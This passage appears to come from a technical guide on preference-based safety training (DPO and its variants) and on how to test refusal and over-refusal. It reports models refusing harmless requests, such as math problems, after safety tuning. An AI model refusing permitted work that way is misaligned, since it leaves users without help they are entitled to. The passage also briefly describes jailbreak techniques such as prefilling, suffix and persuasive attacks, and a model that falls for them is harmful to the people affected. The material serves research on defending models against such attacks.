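Razin and colleagues tested how displacement affects safety in two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two replies to each of a set of requests from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled the replies as refusals or non-refusals. If the labels differed, the refusal was the preferred reply. If they matched, a separate reward model chose the preferred reply.

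Because the models were already fairly safe, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. One request was for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined to write the email in its preferred reply and declined to help with a pyramid scheme in its dispreferred reply. After DPO, Llama wrote the email.

On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on the test requests. The preferred replies' average log-probability fell by 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. This damage took only 12 updates, since there were about 370 training requests in batches of 32.

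Training on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training separately on pairs of two non-refusals. The second result is less surprising, since the preferred reply in such a pair may itself be harmful.

### Filtering, an SFT term or clearer pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, adding an SFT term to the loss, and replacing the pairs with "gold" ones. Each gold pair combined a human-labelled refusal with a human-labelled non-refusal, and the responses came from a variety of models.

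| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| Original pairs, filtered by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| Original pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Filtering led to more refusals than the SFT term did, although the preferred replies still became much less likely. The lost probability apparently moved to other refusals, which made the displacement benign. A developer who tracked only the log-probability of the safe reply would have wrongly chosen the SFT term.

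The benefit of filtering may come partly from training less. The filtered run kept 5% of 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch, so it probably made a single update. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. The comparison includes no run on a random sample of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of choosing the right pairs from the effect of training less. Other runs suggest that the choice does matter, because training only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals was harmful.

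The SFT term adds the negative log-probability of the safe reply to the DPO loss, multiplied by a constant λ:

L_total = L_DPO − λ × ln π_θ(s | x)

The SFT term separates the two outcomes with equal DPO loss in the worked example. With λ = 0.1, their total losses are about 3.5 and 6.0. The term also makes the upward push on the safe reply stronger than the downward push on the harmful one. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the safe reply up and the harmful reply down with a strength of 0.05 each, and the SFT term adds 0.1 to the upward push. When the margin reaches 3.5, the DPO push has shrunk to about 0.003, but the SFT push is still 0.1. If the software averages the SFT loss over tokens, the SFT push is much weaker, and λ has to be larger to have the same effect.

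Razin and colleagues tried λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose the value that produced the most refusals on the training requests, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. The term may have helped less than filtering because, when neither reply in a pair is a refusal, it trains the model directly toward a reply that complies. It should do better when a reviewer has checked the preferred replies.

Shi and colleagues note that Meta and Nvidia used the term in general training, for Llama 3.1 and Nemotron, to preserve formatting and keep the preferred replies likely. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the term had little effect on performance where it couldn't change the likelihood, and replies also got worse when the likelihood was too high. For refusals, too large a λ would turn the run into SFT on the stored wording and make the replies less varied, as fixed refusals do.

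Gold pairs are the most direct remedy because they remove the similarity between the two replies. However, the gold runs used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate in the other runs, so part of their advantage may come from smaller updates. Replies from other models also tend to start with a low log-probability, which gives them more room to rise. The result supports using pairs with clear contrast but provides little evidence about who should write the replies. Self-generated safe replies, which did better in *More is Less*, can provide the same contrast if the dispreferred reply is harmful.

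A developer should therefore remove every pair whose two replies have the same safety label, then rank the rest by length-normalized CHES and inspect the highest-scoring pairs. If the safe reply's probability still falls and the samples get worse, the developer should next lower the learning rate and add a small SFT term.

### When one reply refuses and the other complies

The collapse in refusals mainly shows the risk of collecting pairs automatically from a model that already refuses. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores, and the gold pairs, all of this kind, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement happens everywhere, and they point to many successful uses of DPO.

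Displacement can still occur when one reply is safe and the other harmful. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models with DPO on a public safety dataset, and the preferred replies became clearly less likely, although the models still resisted harmful requests well. The risk is probably greater when the preferred reply is a limited answer rather than a refusal. For example, a safe overview of how ransomware works shares most of its content with a harmful explanation, so their hidden embeddings may be close. These pairs deserve the closest inspection.

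Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute it to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the dispreferred reply also takes probability from the preferred one. They change the optimizer so that it avoids directions in which the loss curves sharply. Razin and colleagues had already examined an earlier version of this explanation, which treats the hidden embeddings as fixed. They prove that under that assumption the preferred reply never loses probability, because the upward push on it offsets the squeeze. Squeezing may still contribute to displacement in a real model, but an explanation also has to account for how the hidden embeddings change.

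The push against the dispreferred reply may also be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, took replies from the end of a DPO run and calculated whether each part of the loss, at earlier checkpoints, would have made those replies more likely. On requests like those in the training data, the push toward preferred replies contributed most to the increase. On a different set of requests, it contributed more early in the run, but the push against dispreferred replies contributed more later. If this also holds for safety, weakening that push or stopping very early could reduce how well refusals generalize to new requests. The experiments used general helpfulness data and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so this remains to be tested.

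Several recent methods change the loss instead of the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on the rejected reply depending on the pair's current probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term meant to conserve the total probability of the two replies. In the worked example, where the harmful reply starts at a log-probability of −30 and the safe one at −40, strict conservation would require the safe reply to rise to about −30 as the harmful one disappears. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the Kullback–Leibler penalty that keep the method simple without driving both probabilities toward zero.

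Other work suggests that the developer may not need to throw similar pairs away. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats them as informative about the goal but unsuitable for direct use in a fixed DPO loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) moves difficult pairs into SFT, which worked better than adding an SFT term to the DPO loss for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. Similarly, when both replies in a pair are refusals and the preferred one meets the specification, the developer can use that one as an SFT example and drop the other, so that nothing in the run trains the model against refusing.

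## Testing on harmful and harmless requests

After training, the developer should give the same test requests to the model as it was before DPO and as it is now. Otherwise, nobody can tell which faults DPO caused. The tests should also use the product's own system prompt and chat template. In *SORRY-Bench*, when Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) left out the template's markers, the share of unsafe requests that Llama 2 and Gemma models helped with rose by 7 to 30 percentage points.

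### Four separate measures

| Measure | Requests | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed replies | Harmful, from every category in the specification | Replies of the kind the specification asks for |
| Unsafe replies | Harmful, in plain and rephrased versions | Replies that give hazardous help |
| Over-refusal | Harmless, both ordinary and alarming in wording | Refusals, including evasive answers |
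| Loss of ability | Tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and chat | The change in score since before DPO |

The first two measures need separate labels because a reply can be safe and still be the wrong kind. A bare refusal to someone in despair gives no hazardous help, but it leaves out the crisis contacts that the specification requires. The kind of reply was easy to recognize in older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so the judge has to check each reply against the specification's lists of what to include and leave out.

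A refusal rate can't replace these measures. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 99.5% of unsafe requests and GPT-4 refused 97.5%, so the two models look almost equal. But Llama 2 also fully refused 38% of harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. A refusal rate also counts limited answers as failures, even when the specification asks for them.

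Xie and colleagues count any reply without substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense, so a model that DPO has damaged may get a better safety score. Refusals can also be mistaken for lost ability. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model for safety, after which it refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school math problems. A test that recorded only correct answers would have made it look as if the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic. Ability tests should therefore count refusals and wrong answers separately.

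Tests on harmless requests should also include written answers. Developers often use multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and ARC. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both, along with two over-refusal tests. Test software can score multiple-choice questions using the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, so a model might keep its score while refusing the same questions in a chat. Checking whether the model still has hazardous knowledge requires different tests from these four.

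### Harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench

HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), contains 510 harmful tasks in seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 come with a supporting text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. The tasks with a supporting text are closer to real misuse because a search engine is little help with them. In a small trial, one of the researchers used Google and found answers to half of a sample of AdvBench requests but to none of the HarmBench tasks with a supporting text.

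When building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed tasks that many people would have a good reason to request, such as writing an encryption function. This makes HarmBench a poor test of limited answers, which matter most for dual-use requests, so the developer has to write dual-use test requests separately.

A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B judges most replies. It counts a clear attempt at the task as a success for the attacker, even if the reply contains code that doesn't work, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it lacks skill. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens, because length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older phrase-matching measures. They set aside 100 tasks for adjusting a method and 410 for the final test.

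SORRY-Bench has ten requests on each of 44 topics, so it covers subjects more evenly than earlier benchmarks. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier datasets contained about three times as many requests on fraud as on self-harm. Their judge labels a reply as fulfillment if it gives useful help and as refusal if it doesn't, regardless of whether it opens with an apology or "Sure".

The topics include legal advice, which most of the 56 tested models gave freely and many developers would allow. A fulfillment rate like GPT-4o's 30% therefore includes some replies that are not dangerous. The developer should report results by topic and leave out topics that the specification permits.

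### Harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest has 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. The ten types of question include words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 harmful questions by making small changes to the harmless ones, such as turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". They labelled replies by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They counted a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, although the same reply to a harmful request could be the prescribed redirection.

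OR-Bench is much larger. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each as five harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were harmless, and 80,000 remained. Compared with expert labels, the vote let through 16% of harmful requests and rejected 4% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten requests were harmful, 16 harmful and 864 harmless ones would remain, so 1.8% of the final set would be mislabeled.

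The set also has a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless requests, each refused by at least three large or recent models. It includes 600 harmful requests as a check. Results on the hard subset are a poor guide to ordinary use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of it, compared with 73% of the full set, and everyday requests are milder still. Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The finding dates from 2024, but it is still a good reason to include both kinds of request in every comparison.

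*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 requests from ten public collections and described the classic over-refusal collections as close to saturated, so a good XSTest score is now a minimum requirement. The developer also needs harmless counterparts to the specification's own categories and a sample of ordinary requests from users.

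### How often judges are wrong

Reading every reply by hand takes too long for most projects. Xie and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels on 4,400 replies, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. In the full set of labels, 69.6% of replies were refusals, so a judge that called every reply a refusal would be right 69.6% of the time but have a κ of zero.

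| Judge | κ |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B with instructions | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 |

The comparison favored the fine-tuned judge, since its training labels covered other replies to the same requests, while the safety classifiers were built around other definitions of harm. Even so, keyword matching is clearly too crude to identify refusals. In the XSTest study, it counted a sympathetic, helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry".

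A judge that shows high agreement in one study may not show it in other uses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges tested on one model's replies did worse on replies from other models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognize violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) covers 35,508 replies to Chinese requests and found that no judge was best on every measure.

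Errors can go in either direction. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 jailbreak attempts. The automated judge had missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall and 33% of those in biology, but it rarely raised a false alarm. The judges behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as hazardous. With those error rates, a model that gave unsafe replies 2% of the time would appear to give them almost 39% of the time:

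0.02 × 0.836 + 0.98 × 0.379 ≈ 0.388

A developer who knows both of the judge's error rates can estimate the true rate from the measured one, but a small error in either can change the estimate substantially. If the real rate of false alarms were 36% instead of 37.9%, the same measured rate of 38.8% would imply a true rate of about 6%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating its rates as precise and instead compares each model with a fixed reference. This removes some of the judge's error, but not all of it if the judge's error rates differ between the two models' styles.

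A developer can first test a judge on the HarmBench validation set, as *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) does. The set contains 596 request-reply pairs, each labelled by three people. Two people should then label a sample of the new model's replies in each category, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include every reply the judge flags as unsafe, if there aren't too many, and a random selection of those it passes.

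Testing for over-refusal needs its own rules. Kim and Kim told their human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main information requested. Under this rule, if a user asks how to encrypt a backup folder and the model gives only general remarks on security, the reply counts as a refusal.

### Other wordings, languages and conversations

Xie and colleagues tested eight models on SORRY-Bench's reworded requests. Turning instructions into questions slightly reduced unsafe help from most models, while technical vocabulary increased it by 8 to 19 percentage points. Persuasive wording increased it in 39 of 40 comparisons, by up to 67 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but a test with only blunt instructions would still miss such weaknesses.

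Translating harmful requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi raised Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe help by 55 to 60 points but lowered Mistral-7B's by 28 to 58. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to Mistral's difficulty with these languages, so it doesn't mean that Mistral was safer. A developer can check for this difficulty by asking the model harmless questions in the same language. If the model can't answer those either, a low rate of unsafe replies isn't evidence that it is safe.

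The judge also has to work in the language being tested. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three automated judges to Llama 2's replies to requests in languages with little training data. Keyword matching gave a jailbreak success rate of 92%, a fine-tuned classifier 50% and a language model with a detailed scoring guide 2%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which is closest to the true rate. Over-refusal tests have the same problem. OR-Bench's keyword detector works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added French and German phrases taken from the models' own replies. Translating the English list could have missed phrases that the models use.

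To test behaviour in conversations, developers need to compare a model's replies to the same request with and without earlier turns. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* studies whether an earlier request changes the reply to a later one. It reports that the door-in-the-face technique backfired on some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so an earlier turn can also make a model more cautious. Its main experiment used only 60 requests of one type. A product's developer should test harmful requests that follow an innocent conversation and harmless requests that follow a refusal. A model that stays more cautious after one refusal will frustrate users who rephrase a request to make a legitimate purpose clear.

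### Two calculations

Suppose the model gives no unsafe replies in 300 independent trials. Its true rate of unsafe replies may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result is compatible with a rate of about one unsafe reply per 100 harmful requests. When a test produces no unsafe replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. A single SORRY-Bench topic has only ten requests, so even a perfect result leaves a bound of 26%.

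The 1% bound on the rate of unsafe replies assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty requests in ten wordings each make 300 trials, but if the model treats all wordings of a request alike, they count as only 30, and the bound rises to 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge misses 23.6% of unsafe replies, the 1% bound becomes 1.3%. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a new kind of jailbreak.

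The second calculation concerns over-refusal. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the model refuses 2% of the harmless ones:

99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

A model that refuses 2% of 99,900 harmless requests refuses 1,998 of them. Even if it also refuses all 100 harmful requests, about 95% of its refusals are of harmless ones. Cutting over-refusal from 2% to 1% would let it answer 999 more harmless requests, while raising the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 99% would prevent four more harmful replies. Those four could still matter more if they concern biological weapons, because these counts don't measure how much harm a reply could do.

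The 2% has to be the refusal rate for ordinary traffic. If it was measured only on harmless requests that sound alarming, and only one in 20 of the product's harmless requests sounds alarming, the model would refuse about 100 people, assuming it answers all the others.

### How over-refusal arises

A model trained only to refuse harmful requests can lower its loss by basing its refusals on any feature those requests share. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, or excessive sensitivity to certain words. If "kill" appears in the safety data only in violent requests, the model may learn to refuse any request containing it. They couldn't check this against Llama 2's training data, which Meta hadn't published. Kim and Kim's tests with single words such as "money" support the idea more directly.

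In March 2026, Xue and colleagues extended the explanation to wording that isn't alarming. They define a refusal trigger as any part of a harmful training request that doesn't directly show harmful intent. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Its triggers include making a video, endorsing a product and the phrase "Can you help me". If a refusal always follows these triggers in training, the model may learn to refuse because of them.

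To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request as a harmless one that kept as much of the original as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new request, they repeated the rewrite. They then made three further versions, each less similar to the original. The table shows how often these harmless requests were refused by a Llama 3 model that originally refused very little.

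| Harmless test requests | Before safety training | After training on refusals only | After training with 80% of the weight on harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Rewritten freely | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is the most informative. Training only on refusals doesn't teach a model to answer anything, but when the training data also included harmless examples, the model refused less often as requests became less similar to the harmful originals. In another experiment, with Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its hidden states than those it answered. This correlation doesn't prove that the closeness caused the refusals.

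### A remedy with matched examples

Developers often add general harmless examples to safety data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The next table shows the results for the same Llama 3 model after SFT.

| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
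| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Koala, everyday chat | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K, math problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard part | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful requests not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |

The matched examples prevented much of the over-refusal, but the model also failed to refuse a few more harmful requests. In these results, refusals remain above the original level on every harmless test, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings them below it. The model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench requests.

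The two sets of examples differ in size and style as well as in how closely they match the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues separated these factors better in a further experiment. When they built the harmless examples from looser rewrites of the triggers, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then to 60.3%, about as high as with Alpaca. The closeness of the match therefore seems to matter a great deal.

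Triggers don't explain why the model trained with general harmless examples refused nearly all the math problems, which have little in common with requests for crime. It had probably learned to refuse almost anything unlike its harmless examples. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, so the "not refused" figures may include harmless replies. They tested three methods: SFT, SFT with a short compliant opening before the refusal, and reinforcement learning. They didn't test DPO. Matched examples reduced over-refusal with all three methods, so they are a reasonable choice for DPO data too, though the size of the benefit is unknown.

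### Using similar requests to find and correct the fault

Testing a model on similar requests makes it easier to see which part of a request it is responding to. If it refuses both "Write a program that encrypts an office's files for ransom" and "How do I encrypt our office's backup folder?", it hasn't learned to distinguish the harmful request from the harmless one. The developer can then change one element at a time. If the model explains how to compress the backup folder but won't explain how to encrypt a personal diary, the word "encrypt" is the likely trigger. If it refuses every question about offices, the mention of an office is the more likely trigger.

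A useful measure is the number of pairs in which the model gives a prescribed reply to the harmful request and a useful answer to the harmless one. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that complies with everything. This number can't be calculated from separate averages for harmful and harmless requests. If a model is right on 95 of 100 harmful requests and 90 of their harmless counterparts, it may have got both right in anywhere from 85 to 90 pairs.

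Each mistaken refusal can also serve as the dispreferred reply in a new DPO pair. The developer should add the harmful counterpart of the request, with its safe reply, so that "encrypt" appears both in requests the model should answer and in requests it should decline. The new pairs should not include any test requests.

During the next run, the developer can track the probability of refusal for both requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates this probability from a list of refusals, much as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* does. The list includes "No," which can also begin a helpful answer, so the developer still needs to sample replies. If training works, the probability stays high for the ransomware request and falls for the backup question. If both fall together, the model is becoming less cautious in general, and the developer should add more harmful counterparts before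 continuing. All four measures also apply to versions of DPO that change the loss to limit over-refusal.

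## Versions of DPO designed for safety

Versions of DPO designed for safety still train on preference pairs but change how the loss uses them, and each addresses a particular problem. A dataset may label an unsafe reply as preferred because it is more helpful. DPO may lower the probability of the harmful reply without making the safe one likely. The model may drift until it refuses harmless requests, or a few pairs may have too much influence on the result. In the formulas below, as before, s is the safe reply, h is the harmful reply and m is the margin.

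### Conflict between helpfulness and safety

Because DPO on helpfulness labels can make ransomware more likely, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, start from a stricter goal. The model should maximize the RLHF objective, subject to the condition that

c(x, y) ≤ 0

for every reply y it might give, where c is a cost that is positive for unsafe replies. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, pursues this goal with a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. SafeDPO needs only a label for whether each reply is safe, which it uses to change the pairs before training.

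| Reply marked as preferred | Other reply | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the pair and adds a safety margin |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two replies and adds a safety margin |
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the pair, as in ordinary DPO |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

For a pair with one safe and one unsafe reply, the loss is

L = −ln σ(m − Δ)

where Δ is a positive constant, the safety margin. For a pair of two safe replies, Δ is zero.

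*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives these steps by subtracting a constant C from the reward of every unsafe reply, which multiplies the reply's probability under the best model by e^(−C/β) relative to safe replies. Once C exceeds the difference in helpfulness, the safe reply has the higher reward, which justifies the swap. If both replies are unsafe, a large C leaves both with almost no probability, so their order hardly matters. In this derivation Δ is C, although Kim and colleagues had added it as an extra setting to strengthen safety.

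The safety margin Δ keeps a pair influential for longer. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes σ(Δ − m), so with Δ = 2 it starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5 and is still 0.18 when m reaches 3.5, where plain DPO's weight is 0.03. The starting loss for such a pair is 2.13, so a developer can't check the reference model by looking for plain DPO's starting loss of 0.693. Δ doesn't change the direction of the update, which still raises the probability of the safe reply and lowers that of the harmful one with equal weight. Likelihood displacement therefore remains possible, and Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the preferred replies became much less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO.

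SafeDPO discards pairs of two unsafe replies, but the model may badly need a safe example for those requests, so the developer should write one instead of dropping the request. SafeDPO also keeps pairs of two refusals, the kind that reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. If a developer has built every pair from a specification, with a safe reply preferred over a harmful one, SafeDPO has no pairs to swap or discard and differs from DPO only by adding Δ.

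Constrained DPO uses scores instead of labels. It ranks the replies by

r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)

where r is a reward for helpfulness and λ sets the price of harm. Suppose the ransomware has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5 the ransomware wins by 3 to 1.5, and with λ = 1 the refusal wins by 2 to 1. The method therefore depends on choosing λ well, and it needs a reward model and a cost model to prepare the data.

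SACPO first aligns the model for helpfulness and then realigns it for safety. This avoids combining the two in a single score but takes two training stages.

BSO, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, keeps SafeDPO's data steps and changes how strongly training responds to each pair. Let R = e^(Δ − m), which is large while the model has made little progress on a pair. SafeDPO's loss is then ln(1 + R), and its weight, R / (1 + R), never exceeds 1. The version of BSO that Nguyen and colleagues recommend uses the weight

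(R^(1+a) + R^(−a)) / k

where a and k are positive constants. The first term puts much more emphasis on pairs with a large R. But the second term grows as R approaches zero, so pairs that the model already separates well never stop pushing, and the loss has no lower limit. The published analysis covers only values of R near 1 and very large ones. The best settings in the ablations, a = 0.2 and C = 30, also imply a starting weight above 10^15 before division by k. Anyone reproducing the method needs to find out how the code keeps this stable.

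On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, BSO scored better on both helpfulness and safety than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF. Nguyen and colleagues describe BSO as adding one setting to DPO, but they tuned two, C and a. On the Qwen model, both scores collapsed when a reached 0.6. The scores came from automated reward and cost models, which don't measure over-refusal directly.

### Weak reinforcement of the safe reply

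Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO stops raising the probability of the safe reply too early. The same weight, σ(−m), scales both the increase for the safe reply and the decrease for the harmful one. Once the harmful reply has become unlikely enough, the weight is close to zero, and training barely raises the safe reply even if it is still unlikely. This happens in outcome B of the worked example, where both replies become much less likely. Zhao and colleagues say the increase stops when the safe reply has gained only slightly more than the harmful one, but this overstates the problem at ordinary settings, because with β = 0.1 the relative change has to reach 35 before the weight falls to 0.03.

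Their second objection is that DPO doesn't explicitly penalize text outside the preference pairs. An update that favors the refusal in a pair over the harmful reply may also make unrelated replies more likely, including harmful replies to new kinds of attack.

Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), replaces the shared margin with two separate terms:

L = −ln π_θ(s | x, h_<k) − (2/β) × ln σ(−β × ln(π_θ(h | x) / π_ref(h | x)))

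The first term is SFT on the safe reply, with the text h_<k inserted after the request. This text is the beginning of the harmful reply, cut off after a random number of tokens. In the ransomware example, the model would be given the request followed by "Sure. This program opens each shared folder" and trained to continue with a refusal. This prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the answer. Ordinary preference pairs contain no examples of a model breaking off an answer it has begun.

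The second term, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), comes from unlearning research and makes the harmful reply less likely than it was under the reference model. Its push starts with a strength of 1. With β = 0.1, it shrinks to about 0.09 after the harmful reply's log-probability has fallen by 30. The push toward the safe reply stays at 1 throughout. (The gradient printed in the paper leaves out a factor of 2 and so understates the push against the harmful reply.)

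A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives each token of the safe reply its own weight:

w_t = (π*(s_t) / π_ref(s_t))^(1/τ)

Here π*(s_t) is the probability that a model that refuses well assigns to token t, and τ controls how much the weights vary. If that model gives "However" a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the weight is 4 when τ = 1. Words such as "However" and "Sorry" often mark the turn from compliance to refusal, so training concentrates on them. W-DOOR weights each token separately, whereas Alignment-Weighted DPO uses one weight for the reasoning and another for the answer. In practice π* can be a model already trained with DPO, so W-DOOR may need a DPO run first. Emphasizing "Sorry" could also encourage the stock openings that increased over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiments.

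To preserve general abilities, both versions mix in SFT on harmless requests:

L_total = α × L + (1 − α) × L_harmless

Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, used it to write the harmful replies, and checked the pairs by hand. They report that DOOR and W-DOOR made attacks succeed substantially less often, particularly prefilling attacks and suffix attacks, which append specially chosen text to a request. The models also resisted multi-turn attacks better.

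The gain against prefilling is the least surprising, since the training examples imitate that attack. Training ran for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, a severe test for DPO because its margins keep growing with every pass. A shorter run might have shown a smaller difference between DOOR and DPO. A developer can get part of DOOR's benefit without changing the loss, by adding the start of a harmful answer to the request in some ordinary DPO pairs. Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes DPO both with and without such examples.

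### Drift and over-refusal

The DPO loss for a safety pair keeps falling however wide the margin becomes. Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to give the relative change a finite target:

L = (d_s − d_h − 1/(2κ))²

Here d_s and d_h are the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities since the start of training, and κ sets the target. With κ = 0.1 the target is 5, and exceeding it raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount.

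IPO's fixed target can stop training too soon. In the worked example, the harmful reply's log-probability starts 10 higher than the safe reply's. With a target of 5, the IPO loss reaches zero while the harmful reply is still about 150 times as likely as the safe one. For the safe reply to become more likely, the target has to exceed the initial gap, which differs from pair to pair. The IPO loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities, so it doesn't rule out displacement.

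Suan, Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, compares the replies' current probabilities and penalizes each reply's drift separately:

L = −ln σ(ln(π_θ(s | x) / π_θ(h | x)) + τ) + β × [ln cosh(d_s/2) + ln cosh(d_h/2)]

The first term's gradient is large while the harmful reply is more likely than the safe one, and it fades soon after the safe reply becomes more likely. A positive τ makes it fade earlier, the opposite of Δ in SafeDPO. In the second term, cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, and ln cosh(d/2) is zero when a reply's log-probability is the same as under the reference model and grows as it moves in either direction. This term's gradient toward the reference model never exceeds β/2 for either reply, so it can't outweigh the first term when β is small.

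The two terms eventually balance. If the two log-probabilities could move independently, training on the example pair alone with β = 0.1 and τ = 1 would converge with the safe reply about seven times as likely as the harmful one. With β = 1, the harmful reply would still be about 2.6 times as likely as the safe one.

The next table shows four losses applied to the worked example, in which the safe reply starts at −40 and the harmful one at −30. It uses β = 0.1, κ = 0.1 and τ = 1, and leaves out DOOR's partial answers. The values are comparable only within a row.

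| Loss | Before training | Early (−38, −33) | Outcome A (−35, −60) | Outcome B (−60, −85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
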